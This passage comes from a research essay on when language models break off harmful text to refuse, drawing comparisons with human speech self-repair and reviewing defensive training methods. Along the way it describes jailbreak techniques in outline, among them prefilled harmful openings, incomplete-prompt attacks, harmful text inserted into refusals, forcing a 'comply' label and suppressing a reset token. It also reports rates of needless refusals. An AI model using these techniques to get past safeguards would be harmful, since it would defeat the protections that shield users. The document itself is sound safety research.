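Strong evidence raises the chance of refusal by about 2 percentage points in mid-clause and by 45 at the full stop. This looks like a large interaction, but the two factors are independent by design. The comparison should therefore use the log-odds of a refusal, L:

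I = [L(strong, full stop) − L(weak, full stop)] − [L(strong, mid-clause) − L(weak, mid-clause)]

In the table, I is zero, as expected on the grammar account if poor grammar lowers the log-odds of a refusal by a fixed amount. On the boundary account, evidence of harm should have little effect until the clause ends. If strong evidence left the mid-clause figure at 0.1%, I would be log 20, or about 3. On the distance account, I would also be zero, but the full stop would not raise the chance of refusal.

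This quantity has the same form as the difference D proposed for probe readings, and researchers could also calculate it for the refusal signal inside the model. It is a cleaner comparison than D, which compares a full stop with a word several tokens earlier. Calculating it also requires sentences with weak evidence of harm. Kim and colleagues varied whether a sentence was complete, but the questions in their main experiments were all harmful, so their results cannot show whether completeness interacts with the strength of the evidence of harm.

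Researchers would need sentences that no likely ending could make harmless. Otherwise, an interaction could appear just because the model reasonably delayed its decision until it had the rest of the sentence, as readers seem to do with errors of meaning. For example, after "your sister's tea with", the sentence could still end harmlessly with "the dose her doctor prescribed". A full stop rules out that ending and so adds to the evidence of harm.

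The grammatical penalty may also vary. Claude 3.5 Haiku became much less likely to refuse once it had named the first ingredient, even though a refusal was still grammatically possible. Testing several continuations in place of "with", including a dash that would allow an interruption, would show how much the result depends on that word.

### Where readers and models differ

Reading time has no direct equivalent in a language model. A reader can spend longer on a difficult word, but an ordinary model passes every token, including a full stop, through the same layers. Any extra integration at a boundary would have to change what the model computes there, such as which earlier words it attends to.

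A reader can often see the full stop while still looking at the last word, which is why researchers measure the pause on that word. But a model's hidden state at the last word cannot yet reflect the full stop, so researchers have to make the equivalent measurement at the punctuation mark or after it.

People soon forget the exact wording of a sentence after it ends, and they are reluctant to look back across a boundary, so they have a reason to finish interpreting the text when they reach one. Models do not share this reason, because a model keeps its hidden states for every earlier token in the conversation and can attend to them at any later point. For instance, re-inserting the assistant header after 500 tokens of harmful text could still bring about a refusal.

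The largest difference is that readers can recognize a problem mid-clause without having to break off a sentence of their own. A model that refuses mid-clause must abandon what it is writing, so speakers who interrupt themselves are the closer comparison for that step.

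## Human speech: where speakers stop themselves

Speakers who notice a mistake partway through a sentence often break off and say something else, which linguists call self-repair. They can stop almost anywhere, even inside a word, though they often carry on a little further. This matters for refusals because, if people could stop only at the ends of clauses, a model's finishing a harmful sentence before refusing might be a normal consequence of producing language.

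### Levelt's recordings

The classic study, *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (Levelt, 1983), uses recordings of 53 Dutch speakers, who each described 53 patterns of coloured dots joined by lines so that a listener could draw them. They repaired their speech 959 times in 2,809 descriptions. One speaker said, in translation, "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue". The mistake was "left", and the speaker continued for three more syllables before breaking off after "to" and starting again at "from".

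Levelt tested what the paper calls the main interruption rule, that speakers stop talking as soon as they notice something that needs repair. The rule allows for a reaction time of about 200 ms but doesn't depend on grammar, so speakers could stop at any point in a phrase or word.

The table covers the two main kinds of repair. In an error repair, the speaker corrects a mistake, such as saying "red" instead of "black". In an appropriateness repair, the speaker clarifies words that were true but vague or ambiguous, as when a speaker changed "a blue spot" to "a blue disc".

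| Where the speaker stopped | Error repairs (399) | Appropriateness repairs (290) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the trouble word | 23% | 7% |
| At the end of the trouble word | 48% | 53% |
| Inside a later word | 5% | 3% |
| At the end of a later word | 24% | 36% |

About half of these stops came at the end of the trouble word, and one in five broke a word in two.

Levelt also recorded whether each stop between words came at the end of a phrase, such as "to the yellow dot". This was true of 74% of stops straight after the trouble word and 66% of later ones. When stops inside words are included, about 45% of all stops left a phrase unfinished. A clause with an unfinished phrase is itself unfinished, so at least that share of stops came mid-clause.

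### Finishing words and phrases

Nooteboom had proposed a stricter rule in 1980, that speakers sometimes break off the word that contains the error but never a later one. He based it on speech errors that the linguist Meringer published in 1908. Levelt found 30 exceptions, including "Straight on to no–, oh no, sorry, right to node red", where the speaker broke off "node" to correct "straight on". Meringer had written the errors down from memory and may have missed such cases.

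Nooteboom's rule still holds as a tendency. Speakers broke a word in 26% of stops inside or straight after the trouble word, compared with 13% of later stops. Levelt's explanation is that breaking a word tells the listener that the word is wrong, so speakers avoid breaking correct words. His explanation also fits the low figure for appropriateness repairs. The tendency doesn't seem to come from any physical difficulty in stopping, because 39% of the broken words left a fragment that could not be a Dutch word.

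Speakers who stop at the end of a phrase may have noticed trouble earlier and finished the phrase, or they may not have noticed it until near the end. Of delayed stops, 66% came at phrase ends, compared with 58% of matched points in other sentences by the same speakers. If speakers were delaying their stops to finish phrases, the preference for phrase ends should have been stronger in delayed stops than in immediate ones. It was not, and Levelt concluded that people are more likely to notice trouble near the end of a phrase.

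Speakers corrected 218 wrong colour names and left 254 uncorrected. They corrected 57% of those at the end of a phrase, but as few as about 15% of those earlier in a phrase. However, a colour name in the middle of a phrase was usually an adjective, as in "the yellow dot", while one at the end often stood for the dot itself, as in "to yellow". Speakers may have noticed errors more often in the second case because the colour was all they had to convey.

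If Levelt is right, stops can gather at phrase ends even when nothing prevents a speaker from stopping earlier. The boundary account similarly attributes late refusals to the model selecting them late. But Levelt could observe only when people stopped, not when they noticed the trouble, so he could not distinguish a speaker who noticed late from one who noticed at once and kept talking.

### How long it takes to stop

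Experimenters can get around this problem by controlling when a speaker has a reason to stop. Slevc and Ferreira (2006), in *Halting in single word production*, had students name pictures as quickly as possible. On a quarter of the trials, the students heard a word other than the picture's name shortly after the picture appeared and had to try not to speak. The researchers counted one of these trials as a success if the student made at most two speech sounds.

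Researchers can't directly time a successful stop, because it produces only silence, so they estimated how long stopping takes by treating naming and stopping as a race. Suppose a student normally starts saying half of the names within 570 ms, and the signal to stop comes at 280 ms. If the student fails to stop half the time, the stopping process must finish at about 570 ms, or about 290 ms after the signal.

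By this method, stopping took an average of 284 ms when the spoken word sounded unlike the picture's name, and 356 ms when it began with the same sounds, as "lantern" does for a picture of a lamp. The students stopped successfully on 39% of trials with unlike-sounding words and 21% of trials with similar-sounding ones. With printed words instead of spoken ones, the average times were closer, at 286 ms and 303 ms. Similarity of meaning had no effect in either version.

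These times include recognizing the signal, so they may differ from the time speakers take to react to their own mistakes. Still, they may help explain why speakers finish so many words. At a typical rate of 150 words a minute, a word takes about 400 ms, so someone who notices a problem halfway through a word will often finish it before the stop takes effect. But this delay cannot explain why Levelt's speakers broke off wrong words more often than correct ones. The experiment used single words, so it doesn't show whether people stop more slowly in the middle of a clause.

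People can also suppress a word before saying any of it. Slevc and Ferreira describe an experiment by Motley, Camden and Baars that led people to accidentally swap the first sounds of word pairs. People made fewer swaps when the result would be a taboo word, as with "hit shed". On trials where they avoided the taboo word, their skin responses rose, which suggests that they had formed the word internally. This may be the closest human parallel to refusal, because the problem with the word was that it was unacceptable to say.

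### Talking on until the repair is ready

Later researchers found that speakers often don't follow Levelt's rule. Blackmer and Mitton (1991), in *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech*, timed 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Callers often began a repair sooner after breaking off than any published model predicted. The researchers concluded that people can plan a correction while they are still talking.

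A rough calculation shows why short gaps are a problem for the rule. Planning a single word takes at least 600 ms, according to Barthel and Levinson (2020). If a speaker notices an error, starts planning the replacement at once and stops 200 ms later, the gap should last at least 400 ms. A shorter gap suggests that the speaker kept talking for longer after noticing the error. It could also mean that the right word was already partly prepared, since the speaker had meant to say it.

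Seyfeddinipur, Kita and Indefrey (2008), in *How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking*, tested whether speakers deliberately delay stopping after they notice a problem. They analysed 448 repairs, comparing the gap between stopping and resuming in major repairs, such as starting the sentence afresh, with the gap in minor ones, such as correcting a single sound. A fresh start needs more planning, so the gap before it should be longer if people stop as soon as they notice trouble. The researchers concluded from the gaps that speakers stop when the repair is ready, and so prioritise fluency over accuracy.

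Speakers vary in how soon they stop and how quickly they resume. In *Temporal organization in lexical self-repair in Colombian Spanish unscripted speech*, Vera Diettes and Plug studied 97 cases in which a speaker replaced one word with another. On average, speakers stopped 515 ms after starting the word they would replace and began the repair 307 ms later, but the time before stopping ranged from 99 to 2,272 ms. Some stopped late and resumed quickly, as they would if they had planned the repair while talking. Others stopped early and resumed late, usually filling the gap with "um" or the Spanish for "I mean". Speakers almost never both stopped late and resumed late.

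Having something else to say also makes it harder to stop. Gambi, Cop and Pickering (2015), in *How do speakers coordinate?*, tested pairs of students who took turns naming pictures. On 9% of trials, a second picture replaced the first after 300 ms, and the student naming the first had to stop as quickly as possible. Students who only had to stop still finished the first name 46.5% of the time. This rose to 63.2% when their partner had to name the new picture, and to about 83% when they had to name it themselves. Hartsuiker and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference in people working alone (21.5% against 53.9%).

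Gambi and colleagues suggest that stopping speech and planning the next word compete for the same mental resources. Speakers may also choose to finish the word they are saying to gain time to plan the next one. In either case, they delay stopping because of what they have to say next, and they stop when they are ready to say it, whether or not the clause is complete.

### Planning in clauses, stopping inside them

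People still seem to plan more than one word at a time. Barthel and Levinson report that preparing even a simple sentence takes about a second and a half. Speakers tend to pause before a new clause, which psychologists often take as a sign of planning, although speakers may also pause there to breathe or to help the listener.

Speech errors are further evidence that speakers plan ahead. In 28 of the 187 colour errors that Levelt analysed, the speaker said the colour they were due to mention next, compared with about 19 expected by chance. In 17 of the 28, that colour belonged to the following sentence, so some speakers may already have been preparing that sentence.

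In Levelt's model of speaking, the speaker first arranges words in units about the size of a clause, then works out their sounds, possibly phrase by phrase, and finally pronounces them. Meanwhile, the speaker checks both their inner speech and the words they have already spoken. If they find a problem, they can stop mid-clause, even though the rest of the clause is already planned.

Larger units matter more when the speaker starts again. Van Wijk and Kempen (1987), in *A dual system for producing self-repairs in spontaneous speech*, prompted people to correct themselves and found that they rebuilt whole grammatical phrases when rewording what they had said, but worked in units of rhythm and intonation when only replacing a word. The speaker who broke off mid-phrase after "from left again to" similarly went back to "from", where an earlier phrase had begun.

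Speakers can even prepare for a stop mid-phrase. English speakers normally pronounce "the" with a weak vowel but sometimes say "thee". In a large collection of conversations, Fox Tree and Clark (1997), in *Pronouncing "the" as "thee" to signal problems in speaking*, found that speakers suspended their speech immediately after 81% of these "thees". These speakers knew trouble was coming and stopped mid-phrase, since a phrase can hardly end with "the".

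### Why a model may find it harder to break off

Comparing speakers with language models requires inference, because none of the experiments tested both. The comparison suggests that producing a sentence in order, with some of it planned ahead, does not by itself force a speaker or a model to finish the clause. If a model almost always finishes the clause, the reason is probably how it selects refusal or what it has learned about text.

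Two explanations for human delays, reaction time and the time needed to prepare a replacement, apply poorly to models. A model computes new probabilities before every token, so a refusal signal that is already strong enough could change the next token. Chat models usually refuse in a few stock phrases, and "I cannot" should need little preparation. Neither explanation would account for a model that has selected refusal but writes another ten tokens of a harmful clause.

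Speakers can also fall silent and leave a fragment, which models seldom do. A speaker can pause after "mix the" without choosing a next word, while a model has to produce another token. That token can be the marker that ends its turn, but in training this marker normally follows a complete reply, so the model is likely to give it a very low probability at that point.

Models have probably also seen few sentences that break off partway. Shriberg (2001), in *To 'errrr' is human*, notes that spontaneous speech contains high rates of repetitions, repairs and false starts, unlike speech read aloud. Writers and editors remove most of these from text before publication. Pretraining data includes some transcripts, dialogue and informal messages in which people break off, but mostly in contexts very different from an assistant's polished reply.

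Speakers use words such as "uh", "no" or "sorry" to show the listener that they have abandoned a sentence. In writing, a dash followed by "no" could serve the same purpose, and it would be grammatical at many points where a bare "I cannot" is not. A model that learned to use such a marker could refuse as soon as it had selected refusal if the grammar account is right, but the marker would make little difference until the clause was complete if the boundary account is right.

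## Training experiments: teaching a model to stop in the middle of a clause

Several groups have trained models on text in which a harmful sentence breaks off and a refusal follows. Ordinary safety data lacks such examples. Most of the groups' tests count harmful replies, so a model that finishes its harmful sentence before refusing can score as well as one that stops immediately.

### Breaking off at a random token

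In the 2024 paper that introduced shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues also proposed a remedy they call safety recovery examples. Each one consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a full refusal, with no transition between the answer and the refusal. If we substitute harmless instructions for the harmful ones, the text might read "Loosen the two screws that hold the I cannot fulfill your request." The researchers note that such text is incoherent and that people writing training data would be unlikely to produce it.

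They set k to 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100. If sentences average 20 tokens, only about one in 20 of these random breaks comes right after a full stop. The researchers wanted the model to be able to refuse further into a reply, but their examples of this mostly teach it to refuse mid-sentence.

For a harmful request x and a harmless request x′, the loss is

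L = −0.2 × log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − 0.8 × log p(y | x′)

where h is the harmful answer, r is the refusal and y is the answer that the model gave to the harmless request before this training. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model does not learn to write them.

The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests. After prefills of 5 to 40 tokens, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42–57% to 2.8–4.5%. An attack that adds an optimized string to the request still worked on 19% of AdvBench requests, down from 66%. General quality dropped slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Few of these instructions sound dangerous, so this test barely measures needless refusals.

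### A refusal target at every token

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) begins with a count of where refusals occur. Across 800 queries under six kinds of attack, Llama 3 8B Instruct used refusal words within the first five tokens in 478 replies and later in only two. The paper's remedy, decoupled refusal training, combines a recovery example with a second term that asks for a refusal after every token of the harmful answer:

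L = −log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − Σₜ log p("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

k can be any length up to the whole harmful answer. A 200-token answer gives the second term 200 targets, while a recovery example has only one switch to refusal. Shrinking updates may make ordinary alignment shallow, but the gradient at these targets starts out large, as it does with recovery examples, so the updates do not shrink until the model has learned the switch.

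This is the most direct attempt to raise the mid-clause hazard, because the second term is lowest when the model refuses at every token, whether or not the grammar allows it. In Llama 3 70B, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 70.6% with standard safety training to 8.8%, while the average score on tests of mathematics, knowledge and general instructions fell only from 81.9 to 81.4. When the researchers started from Meta's own chat version, the attack success rate fell from 34.9% to 2.2% and the average test score fell by about two points. These tests of general ability, too, are poor at detecting needless refusals.

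One of the attacks removes the chat format and turns the request into a statement for the model to complete, much like the KAIST experiments with unfinished sentences. It succeeded 95% of the time after standard safety training, 25% after training with recovery examples and 4% after decoupled refusal training. Each recovery example already contains one mid-sentence break, so the drop from 25% to 4% suggests that one is too few.

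### A token that discards the reply

If grammar delays refusals, a model might stop sooner if it had a way to break off that fits anywhere in a sentence. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *Any-Depth Alignment*, added a reset token to the vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the software discards everything before it and returns only the rest. Pretraining text contains no reset tokens, so the model has not learned that one is out of place mid-clause, and the refusal after it starts a new reply.

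Each training example has a request, the opening of an unsafe answer, the reset token and a safe answer. To choose the break, the researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier judged the opening unsafe. The break can therefore fall in mid-clause, but only after the classifier can recognize the harm. With u for the unsafe opening and s for the safe answer, the loss for imitation is

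L = −log p(reset, s | x, u) − log p(s | x)

Imitation alone taught the models very little. Llama 3 8B reset in 0.2% of its replies to harmful test requests. The researchers then applied DPO with two kinds of pair. The first teaches the model to prefer a reply that starts unsafe, resets and then answers safely over one that is unsafe throughout. The second teaches it to prefer a safe answer over one that starts safe, resets and turns unsafe. The two replies in each pair start with the same tokens, which cancel out of the DPO loss, so this training acts directly only from the point where the replies diverge.

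Llama then reset in 49.9% of its replies, and 1.5% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 5.2% after ordinary DPO. For Gemma 2 2B, unsafe replies fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the resets came after text that was still safe. On the safety tests, resets delayed the first visible token by about a second and lowered the rate of useful output by 12%. The models almost never reset on tests unrelated to safety.

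Someone who runs an open model can also suppress the token. When the researchers lowered its logit by 20, unsafe replies roughly doubled.

Later versions delete less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that a full reset can discard pages of good text because of one bad sentence, and proposes going back to any earlier point and replacing the unsafe text. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model write one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back.

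Where trained models place reset tokens within sentences would be useful evidence on the three accounts. If the models placed them mid-clause as soon as the harm was plain, grammar would look like the main obstacle to refusing there. If the models placed them mostly after full stops, selection itself probably comes late. The first result would be harder to interpret than the second, because the training could have moved the selection earlier.

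### Tuning on unfinished sentences

The KAIST researchers trained models on unfinished harmful requests, and their two papers seem to report conflicting results on how well this works. In the 2025 workshop paper, Kim and colleagues tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, using only complete requests for one version and only unfinished ones for the other. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

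As in the earlier KAIST table, each cell gives harmful replies that never refused, then those that refused later.

| Tuning | Complete question | Unfinished, introducing an example | Unfinished, introducing a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% + 3.3% | 39.0% + 5.2% | 41.0% + 26.2% |
| Complete requests | 0.0% + 0.0% | 0.0% + 14.8% | 1.0% + 42.4% |
| Unfinished requests | 0.5% + 1.0% | 0.5% + 0.5% | 1.0% + 0.0% |

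Ordinary refusal training, which uses complete requests, made the model nearly always refuse in the end but did much less to make it refuse sooner. After the words that introduce a method, 43% of its replies still began harmfully, down from 67% before tuning. Of the replies that began harmfully, the share that went on to refuse rose from 39% to 98%. Tuning on unfinished requests reduced harmful text to about 1%, whether or not a refusal followed.

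*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* reports much weaker protection from what looks like the same training. The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 unfinished requests that ended in a bare comma, words that introduce an example, or words that introduce a method. They called this abrupt refusal tuning because they wanted the model to refuse at once even if the text became incoherent.

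Of the three forms the model trained on, only the method form clearly improved, with fewer harmful replies and earlier refusals. The other two stayed near their original rates. Among the forms the model had not trained on, the numbered step improved, most of the others changed little, and several got worse. The tuning also reduced harm more on complete questions than on the unfinished ones it was designed for.

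Abrupt refusal tuning shortened the refusal distance in Qwen3 4B, but it also led to more harmful replies and worse text. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 usually handles a dangerous request by reinterpreting it as a safe one, and that training it on stock refusals interfered with this. Qwen3 is the only model of this kind that they tuned, so the explanation remains a guess.

### How both results can hold

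Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from which sentence forms each one tested. The workshop paper reported results for two unfinished forms, and its tuned model had probably been trained on both. The longer study tested seven more kinds of added words that its model had not been trained on. The two papers agree on the method form.

The two papers got different results for phrases that introduce an example, which failed in 2026 despite being in the training data. The phrase used in 2025 was longer and rarer and needed a noun after it, while the one used in 2026 was very common and was followed by a comma. The researchers argue that models learn distinctive phrases as shortcuts during tuning but miss phrases that are frequent in harmless text. This explanation fits both results, and it means the 1% figure measures how well a model recognizes particular endings.

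The training format may also have mattered. The longer study used a template that puts the request after one label and the reply after another. In the example it prints, the unfinished sentence is the request, and the refusal opens the reply. A model trained this way learns to refuse at the start of a reply, which is a boundary. The main tests seem to have used no template, so the model had to stop partway through a sentence to refuse. This could explain why results improved more on complete questions, which end at a boundary even without a template. The workshop paper describes its training too briefly to show whether it used the same template.

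The lenient scoring in the longer study could also account for some of the gap. Neither paper reports how often the tuned models refused harmless unfinished sentences, and a model that refused every request without a question mark would have done very well in the 2025 test.

The researchers conclude that abrupt refusal conflicts with the coherence a model learns in pretraining. The conflict is real, but their results do not show that training cannot overcome it. The researchers tuned on 1,000 requests with at most a few endings, whereas decoupled refusal training trains a model to refuse at every token of 3,000 harmful answers. No one seems to have tested that method on the nine KAIST forms.

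### Harmful passages inside a refusal

Lyu and colleagues trained a model on examples of their attack, which cuts off a refusal at a random token and adds a harmful passage. The passage was always 50 tokens long, and the model learned to resume the refusal right after it, wherever in a sentence the passage ended.

For each example, they tried 32 cutting points and kept the one from which the model was most likely to go on with the harm. They ranked the points by

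Φ = (average log probability per token of the harmful continuation) − (average log probability per token of the likeliest refusal)

If the first average is −1 and the second is −3, Φ is 2, and the model is much more likely to continue. The loss is the negative log probability of the refusal from the chosen point, and ordinary answers to harmless instructions are given equal weight.

They also retested recovery examples with a fixed harmful opening of 50 tokens instead of one of random length. The table gives the share of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat after which the model produced no refusal phrase within 50 tokens.

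| Training | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Recovery examples still work well in this later test, but less well when the harmful text appears somewhere other than where the training put it. Insertion training carries over better in Llama 2, where it works almost as well as recovery examples against harmful openings. It carries over less well in Gemma 2 9B, where attacks that began with 25 harmful tokens succeeded 13.8% of the time after insertion training, compared with 7.1% after training on recovery examples.

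In most of these comparisons, failures also become more common once the harmful passage is longer than the 50 tokens used in training. Lyu and colleagues suggest varying the length. Their measure allows 50 tokens for a refusal to appear, which is enough to finish most sentences, so the low rates are evidence of recovery, not of stopping mid-clause.

### Training on hidden states

Some methods leave the text of the examples alone and alter what happens inside the model. In latent adversarial training, an inner step looks for a small change δ to the hidden states that pushes the model towards harmful behaviour, and an outer step adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. In outline, with θ for the weights, the problem is

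minimize over θ the maximum over small δ of −log p(r | x, hidden states + δ)

The training text has no break. The altered states are meant to resemble those of a model that has already started to comply.

Kim and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B model trained in this way, and it did about as well as their own tuning. Its only failures were on unfinished questions, where a few replies began harmfully and then refused. This happened on three of the 210 questions in the example form (1.4%) and seven of the 210 in the method form (3.3%). The researchers interpret these replies as showing the usual delay. The replies are consistent with this, but there are too few to establish it. Because the model's training did not target unfinished sentences, its result is better evidence of transfer than the 1% from tuning on them. However, this is only one model, and the test did not measure needless refusals.

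Circuit breakers, another method from 2024, train a model to move its hidden states on harmful text away from those that would support a harmful continuation. This can in principle work at any token, because the model does not need to find a grammatical way to refuse. The model may also produce nonsense instead of a refusal, which a safety judge would mark as safe but which would not be counted as a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared X-Boundary, a later method of this family, with its own very different approach.

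### Deciding before the reply begins

Ma and colleagues accept that the first tokens determine most of what follows, so they have their model begin with a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label, "comply" or "refuse", and only then the reply. In half of the training conversations, an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns. The other half are harmless. In the simpler of two versions, the reward is 1 if the final label matches the known type of conversation and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise. If empty replies were allowed, a model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and nothing else.

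The table shows the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the rate of needless refusals on two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Safe replies | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added training | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, X-Boundary | 86.3% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
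| Llama 3.1 8B, early decision | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, no added training | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, X-Boundary | 64.6% | 18.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, early decision | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Deciding early gives the best safety in both models. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but Qwen3's needless refusals on XSB more than tripled, to over half of those requests.

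Most of the safety gain depends on the label. When the researchers removed it and kept the assessment, safety fell on every set of attacks, and on attacks written by people it fell below that of the untrained model. Overwriting the label could make the reply safer or less safe. The researchers argue that the design removes the single weak point created by shallow alignment, but to some extent it moves that point to the label, since anyone who can write the start of the model's output can write "comply" there. They also found that training made the reply itself somewhat safer even after a forced label.

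This approach makes harmful sentences less likely to start, but it does not teach a model to stop in mid-clause. The KL divergence between the trained model and the same model with only the new instructions peaks near the label and then gradually disappears. Once the reply is under way, the probability of stopping at each token is therefore probably close to what it was before training.

### Models that do not write from left to right

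An ordinary language model chooses tokens in the order they appear in the text. A diffusion language model starts from a reply made entirely of masks, predicts every masked token at once, fills in some of them and repeats, so it can choose the last word of a sentence before the first.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, separated early in time from early in the text using two open diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Before the first generation step, they fixed a compliant phrase at different places in the reply. In LLaDA's chat version, this raised unsafe replies from 1% to 94% when the phrase was at the very start, but only to 30% when it was three quarters of the way through. The phrase was equally early in time in both cases, so its place in the text matters by itself, which fits a distance account based on position. Timing also matters, since making the models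 settle on a refusal word as soon as it became the top prediction helped most in the first few steps and very little later.

Wang and colleagues also found that a refusal signal appeared at some step in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies. The model settled on a refusal token in only 4% of those replies, compared with 98% of safe ones. A refusal signal can evidently fade even without a half-written sentence to its left. Grammar may still contribute to the fading, because neighbouring words may already be fixed.

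Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, trained diffusion models with a close relative of decoupled refusal training. They masked random tokens in harmful answers and taught the model to fill every mask with the end-of-text token. If M is the set of masked positions and λ the share of tokens masked, the loss on a harmful answer is

L = −(1/λ) Σ log p(end of text at i | request, unmasked tokens), summed over i in M

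The share λ ranged from almost none of the tokens to all of them, so the stopping points could fall anywhere in a clause and at any stage of writing. In safe answers, the model learned to restore the original tokens.

One attack on diffusion models supplies harmful text with gaps for the model to fill. Its success rate against LLaDA was 83% before this training and 1% afterwards, while training on ordinary refusals only lowered it to 80%. Against Dream, the rate fell from 84% to zero. Scores for general ability and mathematics dropped by less than two points in both models, and Jeung and colleagues report no needless refusals on XSTest.

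Stopping mid-clause therefore doesn't have to make a model much less helpful. The choice of token may be part of the reason. Diffusion models use the end-of-text token as padding, so they often produce long runs of it, and it doesn't need a sentence around it. Models that write from left to right are trained mostly on examples where the end marker follows a complete reply. Diffusion models can also use the text on both sides of a gap, which makes the harm easier to recognize. However, the user gets a fragment with no explanation.

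### Classifiers that run beside the model

Jeung and colleagues also use the probability of the end-of-text token as a built-in warning signal. If it exceeds a threshold at the first masked position, the software stops before writing anything, which is up to 19.3 times faster than a normal refusal.

Developers can also run a separate classifier that scores the reply after every token and stops it when the score is too high. The header probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* worked in a similar way at fixed intervals. A classifier can stop a reply in the middle of a clause because the software just ends the text, and it can work even when the model would never refuse. However, it can't catch harm before the harm is recognizable in the text.

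False alarms add up when the classifier checks every token. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.01% per token would wrongly stop about 5% of harmless 500-token replies, if its errors were independent. Kim and colleagues also point out that a classifier is hard to build into an open model that people run themselves. The safety of those models depends mostly on their training.

### What a test of mid-clause safety should report

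A test should measure the refusal hazard at a full stop and at a mid-clause token, with everything else the same. The paired sentences proposed for comparing models with readers would do this, as long as the harm is clear before the two versions diverge. The test should put the text in the model's reply, after the normal assistant header, so that the model has to interrupt itself.

The table extends the earlier calculation, with 20 mid-clause positions and then a full stop, to two kinds of training.

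| | Hazard at each mid-clause token | Hazard at the full stop | Refused before the full stop | Refused by the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.002 | 0.60 | 4% | 62% |
| Training that affects only the boundary | 0.002 | 0.98 | 4% | 98% |
| Training that affects only mid-clause tokens | 0.10 | 0.60 | 88% | 95% |

A test that counted refusals by the end of the sentence would score the second row higher than the third, even though the user in the second row nearly always gets the whole harmful sentence. Tuning on complete requests had roughly this effect in the KAIST experiment.

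Small hazards are hard to measure by sampling. If 300 samples contain no refusal, the true hazard could still be as high as 1%. Researchers could instead add up the model's probabilities for a list of tokens that open a refusal, and use samples to look for ways of stopping that the list misses, such as a dash, a reset token, an end marker or a harmless ending to the sentence. Some of these are not refusals, so researchers should report them separately.

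The test should use sentence forms that were absent from training. With nine forms, researchers could train nine models, each with a different form left out, and test each model on the form it had not seen. They should report the result for each form, because an average could hide a pattern like the one in the 2026 KAIST study, where the method form improved and others got worse.

Finally, every harmful sentence needs a harmless counterpart with the same structure, cut at the same point. If a tuned model stops equally often on both, it has learned to stop at unfinished sentences, whether or not they are harmful.
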